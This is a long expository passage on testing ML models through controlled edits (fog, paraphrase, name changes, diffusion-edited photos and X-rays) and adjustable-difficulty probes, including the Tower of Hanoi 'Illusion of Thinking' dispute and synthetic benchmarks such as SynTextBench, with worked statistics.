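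For the referral model, a short letter about a hot, swollen joint with fever would test minimum functionality, and changing the surname in a letter would test invariance. Adding a temperature of 39.5°C would test direction, because it should never make the case less urgent. The last two tests work on any real letter, even if it is unlabelled. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), which adapts CheckList's edits to large language models, describes the method as checking the relation between two outputs instead of the correctness of one. This description fits invariance and directional tests but not minimum functionality tests.

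The relation can also involve three outputs. If question A means the same as B, and A means the same as C, then B must mean the same as C. Two models matched the labels on about 91% of ordinary question pairs but broke this rule in 8.5% and 9.7% of cases.

A high failure rate can reflect the scoring more than the model's grasp of language. RoBERTa failed 81.8% of a set of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian." It had been trained only on positive and negative examples, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral only if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. A model trained this way was bound to do badly, though the failures still matter to anyone who needs a neutral category.

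CheckList's main practical benefit is that it prompts people to think of tests. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

### Finding the weak spots automatically

People can only write tests for weaknesses they suspect. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *SYNTHEVAL*, use a language model to suggest where to look. Llama 2 writes 100,000 sentences, each prompted with five words from an existing dataset. Llama 2 and the model under test then classify every sentence, and a program ranks the sentences by disagreement:

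|p_tested(y) − p_Llama(y)|

Here y is the label the tested model predicts, and each p is the probability a model gives to y. People study the 10,000 sentences on which the models disagree most and look for recurring phrases. They then guess the cause of the disagreement and write a template with a known answer, which the program fills in many times to test the guess.

In this way Zhao and colleagues found that a RoBERTa model with 92.4% accuracy on a standard test was right on only 10.17% of sentences like "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." They say the model did well on the opposite pattern, where praise is withdrawn, but their table shows 57.29% accuracy on it. Another RoBERTa model, built to detect toxic language, labelled "This book is awful" and similar sentences toxic about 91% of the time.

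The search is automated, but people still supply the answers. Llama 2 scored 93.0% on the standard sentiment test, barely more than the model it was helping to test, so a disagreement between the two identifies a sentence worth checking but not which model is wrong. The comparison also misses mistakes that both models make. Zhao and colleagues noticed that irony confused the models, but they could not turn it into a template. Some of the answers are also debatable. For example, a reader might consider a withdrawn insult neutral, but the two-label test has no neutral option.

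### Damaging photographs by set amounts

Fog doesn't change what object a photograph shows, so image tests can rely on invariance and reuse the original labels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies 15 kinds of damage to photographs from ImageNet, including noise, blur, frost, fog and JPEG compression. Each kind has five levels of severity, because a model may handle light fog but fail in thick fog. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, contains 75 damaged versions of each photograph.

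Some kinds of damage are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, an older network. If E_s is a model's error rate at severity s, its corruption error for one kind of damage is

CE = Σ E_s(model) / Σ E_s(AlexNet)

and the average over the 15 kinds is its overall score. A model can get a good score just by being better at recognising undamaged photographs. A second measure removes this advantage by subtracting the error rate on clean photographs:

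Relative CE = Σ [E_s(model) − E_clean(model)] / Σ [E_s(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)]

Suppose that, at a single severity, AlexNet is wrong on 40% of clean photographs and 80% of foggy ones, and a newer network is wrong on 20% and 62%. Fog adds 42 points to the newer network's error rate and 40 to AlexNet's, so the newer network's relative corruption error is 42/40, or 105%, which makes it slightly less robust to fog by this measure. Its corruption error is still only 62/80, or 77.5%, because it makes fewer errors on clean photographs to begin with. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern between AlexNet and the later ResNet networks, where the overall score improved a lot (to 76.7% for ResNet-50) but relative robustness hardly changed. Someone who wants to know whether a new technique helps against fog needs the relative measure, though someone choosing a camera system for foggy roads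 should still prefer the network with fewer errors in fog.

The original label does not apply at every level of damage. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses ImageNet-C, leaves out the highest severity because the damage often hides the object. Some edits also change more than one thing. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the photographs as lightly compressed JPEGs, so those with added noise also have slight compression damage.

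They also made ImageNet-P, a companion set of short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, for instance by tilting. Its basic measure is the flip probability, the chance that a model's answer changes between neighbouring frames:

FP = P(f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁))

Like any invariance test, this requires no labels.

### Editing what a photograph shows

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can make changes that a program for adding fog cannot, such as replacing one breed of dog with another. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) uses one model to caption a photograph, a language model to change a single aspect of the caption (the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the artistic medium), and a diffusion model to redraw the photograph to match. In one example, ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled behind huskies but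 not behind schnauzers.

Redrawing the photographs could itself cause errors, so Prabhu and colleagues also had the diffusion model reproduce them without edits. The table gives the accuracy of four models in per cent. The last column is a separate calculation, explained below.

| Model | Original | Redrawn, unedited | Edited | Drop after editing | Drop that 5% outdated labels could cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
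| ResNet-50 | 79.86 | 79.86 | 74.01 | 5.85 | 4.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.42 | 85.42 | 79.00 | 6.42 | 4.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42 | 85.24 | 81.18 | 4.24 | 4.3 |
| CLIP | 56.25 | 55.90 | 48.27 | 7.98 | 2.8 |

The unedited copies rule out redrawing as the cause, but not edits that changed the correct answer. In one image labelled "space bar", the edit turned a typewriter into a stapler. Fifteen people examined a sample of 50 edited images and judged the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the other 5% no longer show the labelled object, a model that correctly names what they do show loses a mark on each one it would otherwise have got right. This could account for ConvNeXt's entire drop and about two thirds of ResNet-50's. Prabhu and colleagues consider such cases too rare to matter much, but the drops they report are nearly as small. A sample of 50 is also too small to show whether the true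 share of such images is 2% or 10%.

Diffusion models also learn which things usually appear together, and this can spoil an edit. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, with a chest drain, so the two often appear in the same X-ray. When *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used LANCE's approach to erase a pneumothorax, the drain could disappear too. RadEdit's method marks one region that the diffusion model must change and another that it must preserve. The model can adjust the rest slightly so that no visible border appears.

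Pérez-García and colleagues used it to test whether disease detectors relied on signs of disease. For Covid-19, they trained a detector on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. Such a detector can give correct answers by recognising which collection an X-ray came from, for example from the letters that mark the left and right sides of the image. They then erased the signs of Covid-19 from positive X-rays and left those letters in place, so the correct answer for all 2,774 edited images was "negative". They did the same for pneumothorax, erasing the trapped air and keeping the chest drain.

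| Disease | Detector | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | Trained on two separate collections | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| Covid-19 | Trained on one collection | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax | Trained where drains signal disease | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | Also trained to locate drains and disease | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The more careful detectors serve as a control. If the edits had left behind signs of Covid-19, or marks that looked like it, the detector trained on a single collection should have become less accurate too, but its accuracy hardly changed. The control isn't conclusive, because the two detectors might react to different flaws in the images, but flawed edits probably don't explain the other detector's fall from 99.1% to 5.5%.

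The pneumothorax test also shows why researchers might edit X-rays instead of collecting more. The real test set had only 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, and editing produced 628 such images.

Keeping the correct answer unchanged is harder when the answer is a shape. Pérez-García and colleagues added signs of fluid to images of healthy lungs and asked a model to trace the lungs' outlines. Its tracings scored 95.5 out of 100 for matching the original outlines before the edit and 93.9 after it. With LANCE's approach, the score fell to about 79 because the edit had moved the edges of the lungs and made the original outlines incorrect, so it would have been wrong to blame the model for the drop.

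### Rewording questions

For text, the most general edit is a paraphrase. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini reword about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six well-known tests, five times each. They left the answer options unchanged and gave the original and reworded questions to 34 language models. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six versions of 70–85% of the questions, depending on the test.

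Most models also scored lower on the new wordings. On MMLU, a test of 57 school and professional subjects, Lunardi and colleagues compared each model's original score with its scores on 1,000 random mixtures of the wordings. Twenty-eight models did better on the original, five did about the same and one did worse. This count reveals little about the size of the drop, because with thousands of questions the mixtures vary very little in score, and even a tiny drop would put a model among the 28.

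The models' order barely changed, with rank correlations above 0.9 on all six tests. This is limited evidence of robustness, because the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, and differences that large would remain after almost any change of wording.

Among larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models the relation was reversed (−0.51), and Lunardi and colleagues do not fully explain why. One possible reason is that some weak models always chose the same option number, which would make them perfectly consistent even if they knew none of the answers. In the paper's table of scores, four of the weakest models have identical accuracies on every test, all between 22% and 27%, as they would if they had answered this way.

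These results depend on whether the paraphrases kept their meaning, which Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked by hand. As evidence of quality, they cite the fact that models gave more distinct answers as the number of versions increased. But adding a version can never reduce the number of distinct answers, so bad paraphrases would have produced the same pattern. With five paraphrases per question, if only 3% changed the meaning, about 14% of the questions (1 − 0.97⁵) would have at least one faulty version. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' triage study, 13% of the rewritten cases were faulty. Faulty paraphrases could therefore account for a good part of the inconsistency.

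A real drop may occur because the model handles unfamiliar wording poorly or because it was trained on the original questions. Lunardi and colleagues suspect the second cause for older tests, but in their sample of six tests, the link between a test's age and the size of the drop was weak and not statistically significant.

### Names, numbers and irrelevant clauses

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) makes more controlled edits by turning school math word problems into templates, so that a program can change the names and numbers and work out the new answer. This is close to generating tasks from scratch, except that every variant keeps the structure of one original problem.

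*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) uses these templates to study how models react to irrelevant information. Suppose a nurse sees 12 patients in the morning and 9 in the afternoon, and the question is how many appointments she had. A tester could add "3 of the afternoon patients arrived early", which looks usable but does not affect the answer. If a model then answers 18 instead of 21, the cause could be the clause's meaning, the added length, or the presence of an extra number.

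To separate these, the study pairs each irrelevant clause with a filler clause of the same length that uses the same number in a setting unrelated to the calculation, such as "the clinic is on floor 3". A difference in accuracy between the two versions reflects how the model interprets the clause. Length alone seems to matter little. In a related control, padding the problems with harmless text changed accuracy by 0.4 percentage points when models answered directly and by 1.6 points when they wrote out their reasoning.

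It takes some care to judge whether a clause is irrelevant. For example, the clause "3 of the afternoon patients had also come in the morning" would leave the number of appointments at 21 but reduce the number of different patients to 18. If the question just asks how many patients the nurse saw, both answers are defensible, so a model that subtracts 3 has not clearly failed.

### Testing for discrimination

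Changing a name can also reveal whether a model treats people differently. Ribeiro and colleagues include fairness among the abilities to test, and their software supplies lists of male and female names, nationalities and religions for filling in templates. If the referral model gives the same letter a lower priority when the patient has a foreign-sounding name, evaluators can see the problem without knowing the letter's correct category.

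But the changed attribute must be irrelevant to the correct answer. Sudden lower abdominal pain can mean an ectopic pregnancy in a woman but not in a man, so a model that rates the woman's letter as more urgent may be right. A name also conveys other things, such as age and social class, so the tester needs several names for each group. Otherwise, the test may measure only the model's reaction to one name.

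Changing one attribute alone is even harder in images. When LANCE changed "woman" to "lifeguard" in a caption, the resulting edit to the image also altered the person's apparent gender and added muscles. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered their apparent race. A tester who used these images to study the effect of occupation would partly be measuring the effects of race and gender.

A tester can study several attributes together by testing every combination. Four details with two settings each, such as gender, ethnicity, insurance and whether a relative is present, give 16 variants of a letter. To estimate the effect of gender, the tester compares the eight variants about a woman with the eight about a man, and the other details balance out. With one answer per variant, however, the difference between two groups of eight has a standard error of up to 25 percentage points. A single letter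 can therefore reveal only a very large effect, and the tester needs many different letters to find a smaller one.

### Separating the edit from chance

Because each edited item has an original, the tester should compare them in pairs. Suppose a model sorts 500 letters, and 400 are right before rewording and 382 after. If the tester treats these as two unrelated samples, the drop of 3.6 points has a standard error of about 2.6 points and could easily be chance. The pairs contain more information. Say that b = 40 letters went from right to wrong and c = 22 from wrong to right. The standard error of the drop is then

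√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where n is the number of letters, or about 1.6 points. The drop is now more than twice its standard error. The letters that were right both times, or wrong both times, no longer add noise.

The pairs also show that rewording affected at least 62 letters, or 12.4%, even though the overall drop was only 3.6 points. A report should give both figures. The headline drops that Prabhu and colleagues report are differences in average accuracy between the original and edited images, so they cannot show how many results changed in each direction.

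With more than two versions, the tester can also report the share of items that a model gets right in every version, as Gill and colleagues did with their edited passages. This share can depend heavily on the number of versions. If a model gets 95% of letters right in each of six versions and its errors are independent, it will get only 74% of letters right in all six. If it fails on the same letters every time, the share stays at 95%. Variants of one letter, like letters from one template, are not independent, so the tester should calculate uncertainty from the number of original letters, not the number of variants.

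Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same letter can get different answers each time. Lunardi and colleagues avoided this by always taking the most probable answer, so the changes they found in the models' answers cannot come from random sampling. When some of their models instead wrote out five lines of reasoning and gave the majority answer, consistency fell by about 7%, though some of that fall may have been random variation.

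The remedy is to run both versions of each letter at least twice. Suppose a model calls letter i urgent with probability pᵢ, and the edited letter urgent with probability qᵢ. Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and two runs of the edited letter with probability 2qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). One run of each disagrees with probability pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) + qᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Subtracting the average of the first two from the last leaves

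(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

which is zero when the edit has no effect. If a model disagrees with itself on 9% of unchanged letters, and on 12% of letters when the name changes, the name is responsible for the extra 3 points. That corresponds to a typical shift of √0.03, or about 17 percentage points, in the chance of calling a letter urgent.

A shift of that size can occur even if the model favours neither group on average, because a name may raise the urgency of some letters and lower that of others. To detect discrimination against a group, the tester also needs the average of pᵢ − qᵢ. Both the size of the shift and this average are hard to interpret without repeated runs. In the triage study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in 7 of 16 variants of an asthma case. A model that recommends it 44% of the time for the same unchanged case would often produce the same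 split without reacting to race or gender.

### From artificial changes to natural ones

A model that copes with artificial fog and typing errors may still fail when real photographs or letters change in other ways. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The artificial changes included the damage from ImageNet-C and adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to fool a particular model. The natural changes were unmodified images from other sources, such as video frames, objects in a variety of scenes and ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the ImageNet test set with new photographs.

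More accurate models tend to do better everywhere, which can look like robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to the ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the new images from accuracy on the standard test. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test usually score 70% on the new images, and those that score 90% usually score 80%. A model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the new images has an effective robustness of +5 points. A model that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −4 points, even though its accuracy on the new images is slightly higher.

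Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to the damage in ImageNet-C, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. A correlation of 0.24 explains about 6% of the variation, so a high score on ImageNet-C barely helped predict which models would be robust to the new photographs. Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped with several natural changes, though it didn't always help. The best model trained this way lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6.

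A model can also gain effective robustness while becoming less accurate on the changed data. On one set of neighbouring video frames, models trained against adversarial attacks were an average of 6.7 points more accurate than their standard test accuracy predicted. But for ResNet-50, this training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. It lowered accuracy on the standard test even more, which also lowered the prediction.

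None of the natural test sets was designed to measure the effect of fog or a noisy camera, so ImageNet-C's artificial fog might still predict performance in real fog. But the results are evidence against using an average over many kinds of damage as a general measure of robustness. Taori and colleagues report that some individual changes, such as brightness and blur, were better predictors than the average, but none worked consistently. Training against those changes also did not make models substantially more robust to new datasets.

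Other work from the same period broadly agrees, with one exception. According to Taori and colleagues, Djolonga and colleagues reached similar conclusions with 40 models, and Belinkov and Bisk found that robustness to artificial word changes carried over poorly to natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, found that training on artificially distorted images helped models recognise objects in paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Taori and colleagues confirmed this, measuring an effective robustness of 11.2 points for a combination of two such training methods. Robustness therefore seems to transfer better when the artificial change closely resembles the natural one.

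The edited X-rays fit this explanation. Earlier researchers had found on real images that pneumothorax detectors do badly when a drain is present without the disease, and Pérez-García and colleagues reproduced the weakness by editing X-rays to show that combination. This is encouraging evidence for edits that target a suspected cause, but the team knew about the weakness before making the images. They also warn that a drop in performance on edited images may reflect poor edits rather than how the model will perform in practice.

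A hospital can run a small version of Taori and colleagues' comparison by testing several models on the same letters with and without artificial typing errors, and then on labelled letters from a surgery whose doctors type carelessly. If the models whose accuracy falls least with the artificial errors also do better than expected on the real letters, the test with artificial errors is worth repeating whenever the hospital considers a new model.

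## Measuring capability with tasks of adjustable difficulty

A model might sort a letter correctly no matter how a tester rewords it, because the letter is easy to sort. To find out how far the skill extends, the tester has to make the task harder. A capability probe does this in controlled steps until the model begins to fail.

### Building the test

In the test with scattered dates, a program writes letters and the model works out how long a symptom has lasted. The difficulty parameter is n, the number of dated events in each letter. The program produces perhaps 100 letters for each of several values of n, and the tester plots the model's success rate against n. The result is the largest n at which the model reaches a stated success rate.

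The measured capability depends heavily on the required success rate. If a model handles each event correctly 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the answer, its success rate on a letter with n events is 0.99ⁿ. The same model can then handle 10 events at a required success rate of 90%, 22 at 80% and 68 at 50%. The number of letters also matters, because a model that fails all of 25 letters at some level could still have a true success rate of up to 11%.

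Changing n usually changes something else too. A letter with fifty events is longer than one with five, so the tester might add harmless text to the shorter letters to keep the length constant. Hard tasks also tend to require several abilities at once. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) isolates the ability to carry out many simple steps without error. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets a list of words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and the tester can vary the number of turns and the number of words per turn separately. Models were much more accurate at looking up values alone, or adding alone, than at doing both together.

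Generators with a difficulty setting, such as those in Reasoning Gym, already exist for many skills. For agents, the setting can be the size of a simulated computer network.

### Finding facts in long documents

The best-known probe of this kind is the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester hides one sentence in a long stretch of unrelated text, asks a question about it, and varies the length of the text and the position of the sentence. For example, the sentence "The patient is allergic to penicillin" might appear in 200 pages of weather reports, with the question "What is the patient allergic to?" The task is easier than it looks because the sentence stands out from the weather reports and shares the words "patient" and "allergic" with the question.

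*RULER* (2024) keeps the adjustable length but adds harder tasks. *Jamba-1.5* (2024), a developer's report on its own models, lists RULER's 13 tasks. Eight are variants of the needle test, some with several needles. One requires the model to trace a chain of variables, each defined by another. Two require it to find the most common words in the text, so no single sentence contains the answer. In the last two, the model has to answer a question using paragraphs hidden among random ones.

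*RULER* reports results for 17 models on texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The models did perfectly on the widely used needle test, which only requires finding a conspicuous sentence, but almost all of them got worse on the other tasks as the text grew longer. Common faults included copying from the text and answering from general knowledge. These results are from 2024 and are a poor guide to how current models perform, but they are a good reason not to rely on the needle test alone.

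A tester can also remove the words that the question shares with the hidden sentence. The hidden sentence might be "She came out in a rash after taking amoxicillin", with the question "Who should not be given penicillin?" The model then has to know that amoxicillin is a type of penicillin. To separate this knowledge from the effect of length, the tester also asks the question with only the relevant sentence in front of the model. If accuracy is 95% with the sentence alone and 70% with the long text, length accounts for the 25-point drop. If the model fails with the sentence alone, the tester can't learn from the long version how it handles long documents.

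A real patient record is also harder because it contains many sentences that resemble the right one, such as a mention of a relative's allergy or an entry that a doctor later corrected. The tester can use such sentences as filler instead of the weather reports, but only a comparison with real records can show whether the resulting scores predict how well a model handles real records.

Low scores need checking too, because a model that refuses to answer earns no marks even if it could have found the fact. The developers of Jamba could not reproduce the good results that *RULER* had reported for Google's Gemini Pro. When they read its responses, they found that it often refused or failed to answer.

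### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a study of puzzles turned this kind of problem into a public argument. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), at Apple, wrote *The Illusion of Thinking* about reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. They used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
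- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line have to swap sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

A simulator checked each move, so any legal solution counted. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, made 25 attempts at each size. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and was close to zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight discs. Near the point of failure, their written reasoning also became shorter, although most had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general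 problem-solving abilities.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which he credits to Claude Opus. One of his objections is that some answers were too long for the token budget. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so 12 discs require about 41,000 tokens, and 13 require about 82,000, which exceeds the budget. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs. But Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine discs, where the answer takes only about 5,000 tokens. He suggests that the models cut their answers short anyway, and cites a response in which a model wrote that it was stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. This may have happened in some attempts, but it can't explain wrong moves early in an answer. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

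A better objection is that accuracy can drop steeply even if the model works in the same way at every size. Suppose it makes each move correctly with probability p, regardless of the other moves. The chance of a perfect solution is then

p^(2ⁿ − 1)

If errors are independent, a model with 99.9% accuracy per move has about a 36% chance of solving a 10-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake, and about a 2% chance with 12 discs. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so a gradual decline over hundreds of moves looks sudden when plotted against the number of discs.

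Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found, in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, that a formula based on independent errors does not fit real results well. They assume instead that small errors build up over the length of the text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy a on a task of length c is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. The number r is a rate of noise, and q is roughly the number of ways in which the answer can plausibly go wrong. If q is 2, the formula reduces to

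a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this with independent errors, with r chosen so that the two agree at 10 discs.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution, independent errors | Chance of a perfect solution, accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 100% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 83% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 3% |

When errors accumulate, the model is almost perfect at eight discs and nearly always fails at 12, even though r and q stay the same. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results closely, deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. The good fit shows that a steep drop in accuracy is weak evidence that reasoning has broken down. It doesn't prove that errors arise in the way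 they assume, especially as they fitted r and q separately for each model and task.

Shojaee and colleagues' results are also evidence against a fixed error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with 10 discs, but fewer than 50 with 12. If the chance of error per move were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both puzzles. Something about the larger puzzle made each move harder, but it could equally be the difficulty of keeping track of more discs or a failure to understand the method.

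They tried to rule out random sampling as the cause by having DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token. It still failed, at eight discs instead of nine, and they concluded that sampling was not to blame. But the most probable token can still be wrong, so errors could still have accumulated. The change had a much larger effect in Blocks World, where the model failed at four blocks instead of 30.

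In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the solution method, and accuracy hardly changed. They found this surprising because following a method should be easier than finding one. It is less surprising if the models already knew the method and made mistakes in carrying it out. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes such a failure in a small model, Qwen3-4B, which made 22 correct moves with seven discs and then tried to put disc 5 on top of disc 3. It continued making illegal moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, although seven discs require at least 127 moves. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy and requires it to write the position of every disc after each move. This design is more informative because the tester can see whether the model chose the wrong move or chose the right one but recorded the result wrongly.

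Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) addressed the length of the answers more directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request continuing from the last. The model still began to fail at about eight discs, and they attribute the failures partly to limits of "cognition". The experiment does not establish this, because shorter answers remove the output limit but not the need to make 255 correct moves in a row to solve eight discs, which leaves just as many opportunities for error.

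River Crossing had a more basic fault. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the original study counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues now include only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and they note that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, where the solution takes 11 crossings. This is their strongest evidence, because rare slips adding up over the moves can't explain it. A model with independent errors would have to get nearly one move in five wrong to succeed less than 11% of the time over 11 moves.

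However, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the three-pair puzzle easily when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested it with nearly the same prompts. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat for three. More pairs do not necessarily make the puzzle harder. In a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one can bring the boat back, and repeating this takes 100 pairs across in 197 crossings without breaking the rules. The failure at three pairs was therefore a weakness of the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested, not a limit on reasoning models in general.

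### From a score to a capability

A model that scores low on a test may still have the capability being tested, and might show it under other conditions. Trying to find those conditions is called elicitation. A tester should try several conditions before claiming that a model cannot do something.

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. The tester can explain the method, give worked examples or ask the model to write down intermediate results. Raju and Netrapalli used their error model to design a prompt that reduced mistakes. A prompt can also cause failures. In Blocks World, Shojaee and colleagues asked for the shortest solution but accepted any legal one. Lawsen notes that finding the shortest solution is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions may have done extra work that did not count toward its score.

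Tools can make a larger difference. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and reports very high accuracy with answers under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a firm estimate. Shojaee and colleagues reject this kind of test because standard solutions to these puzzles probably appear in the models' training data. They compare it to letting a student use software in a mathematics exam. Both positions are reasonable, because writing a well-known program and listing 32,767 moves are different skills. A hospital that will give its model a date calculator should test the model with the calculator, while a researcher who wants to know how reliably a model follows long procedures should test it without tools.

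A larger response budget can mean more tokens, more attempts or more checking. If a model solves a puzzle 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 25 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. The extra attempts help only if something, such as a puzzle simulator, can identify a correct one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took checking much further with MAKER, a system that combines a language model with several methods of error control. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves. For an even chance of a perfect solution, the error rate per move must be below about one in 1.5 million. MAKER reportedly completed over a million steps without a mistake, but this result measures the whole system rather than a model's ability to write out one long answer. Adding components can also hurt performance. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues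 had two copies of Gemini solve the Tower of Hanoi in conversation, the pair began to struggle at four discs and often moved the same discs back and forth indefinitely.

Fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of the task, is the most thorough method and the hardest to interpret. A model that needs only a few dozen examples probably had most of the skill already, while one that needs many thousands may have learned something new from the training. A single failed training run is also inconclusive. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained small models on the Tower of Hanoi with up to eight discs and tested some of them on 12. One type, Mamba, got at least 99.75% of the tokens right, but the share of completely correct solutions varied with the random seed used in training. Results from only one seed might have overstated or understated what the models could learn.

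The opposite mistake is to infer a general capability from a high score. The models in *RULER* that did perfectly on the needle test had not mastered long documents, and a model that can write a Tower of Hanoi program may only be recalling one. Pang and Wang's model could handle new text-processing functions only when the text stayed the same length. To support a broader claim, the tester needs different tasks that require the same skill. For the hospital's dates, these might be letters in which some events have only relative dates ("two weeks after the fall"), or an unfamiliar task such as working out how long a machine was out of service. GSM-Symbolic's changes to names and numbers are a narrower check because the structure of each problem stays the same.

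### Replacing real tests with artificial ones

Some researchers have tried to use adjustable artificial tasks in place of real tests. As evidence, they usually report the correlation across models between scores on the artificial tasks and scores on real ones.

*On Robustness-Accuracy Characterization of Large Language Models using Synthetic Datasets* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SynTextBench, a text-based test with adjustable difficulty. It tests models that turn a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a simple classifier can then sort. A program builds artificial sentences from words in SentiWordNet, a dictionary that rates words as positive, negative or neutral. A positive sentence contains positive and neutral words, and a negative one contains negative and neutral words. The difficulty parameter p is the share of neutral words, which rises from 0 to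 95% in 20 steps.

At each step, the tester measures the accuracy a_p and the margin δ_p, the average distance between the embeddings and the boundary that separates the two classes. A large margin means that small changes to an embedding will not alter its classification. The score, which Ko and colleagues write as an integral, is equal to

(1/20) · Σ δ_p · max(0, a_p − a_T)

where a_T is the lowest accuracy that the tester considers useful. A model therefore scores well if it stays accurate, with a comfortable margin, as the neutral words increase.

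For nine models, including BERT and T5, the correlation between this score and average accuracy on 14 real language tasks was between 0.93 and 0.96, depending on the number of artificial sentences. The best alternative measure that Ko and colleagues calculated from artificial sentences reached 0.65. The score's correlation with a ranking that combined accuracy and resistance to deliberate word changes was lower, at 0.76.

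These are good results for choosing among models of this type, but SynTextBench covers only sentence classification, and its sentences have no grammar. Ko and colleagues defend the lack of grammar by showing that 86% of a program's classifications of product reviews stayed the same after they removed 284 common words. But the other 14% changed, and a test without grammar cannot detect the problems with negation that Ribeiro and colleagues found in commercial programs.

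SynBench, a similar test for image models, uses even simpler data. *What Would Gauss Say About Representations?* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that generates two classes of random-noise images, one slightly brighter on average than the other. The pixel values in each class follow a normal, or Gaussian, distribution. The difficulty depends on s, the distance from each class's average to the midpoint between the two averages. Unlike with any real collection of photographs, the best possible accuracy is known exactly. It is Φ(s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and it rises from about 54% when s is 0.1 to almost 100% when s is 5.

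The tester passes the images through the model and measures how well a linear classifier can separate the resulting embeddings. If mᵢ and aᵢ are the margin and accuracy for the original images at difficulty i, and m′ᵢ and a′ᵢ are those for the embeddings, the score is

Σ m′ᵢ · max(0, a′ᵢ − 0.7) / Σ mᵢ · max(0, aᵢ − 0.7)

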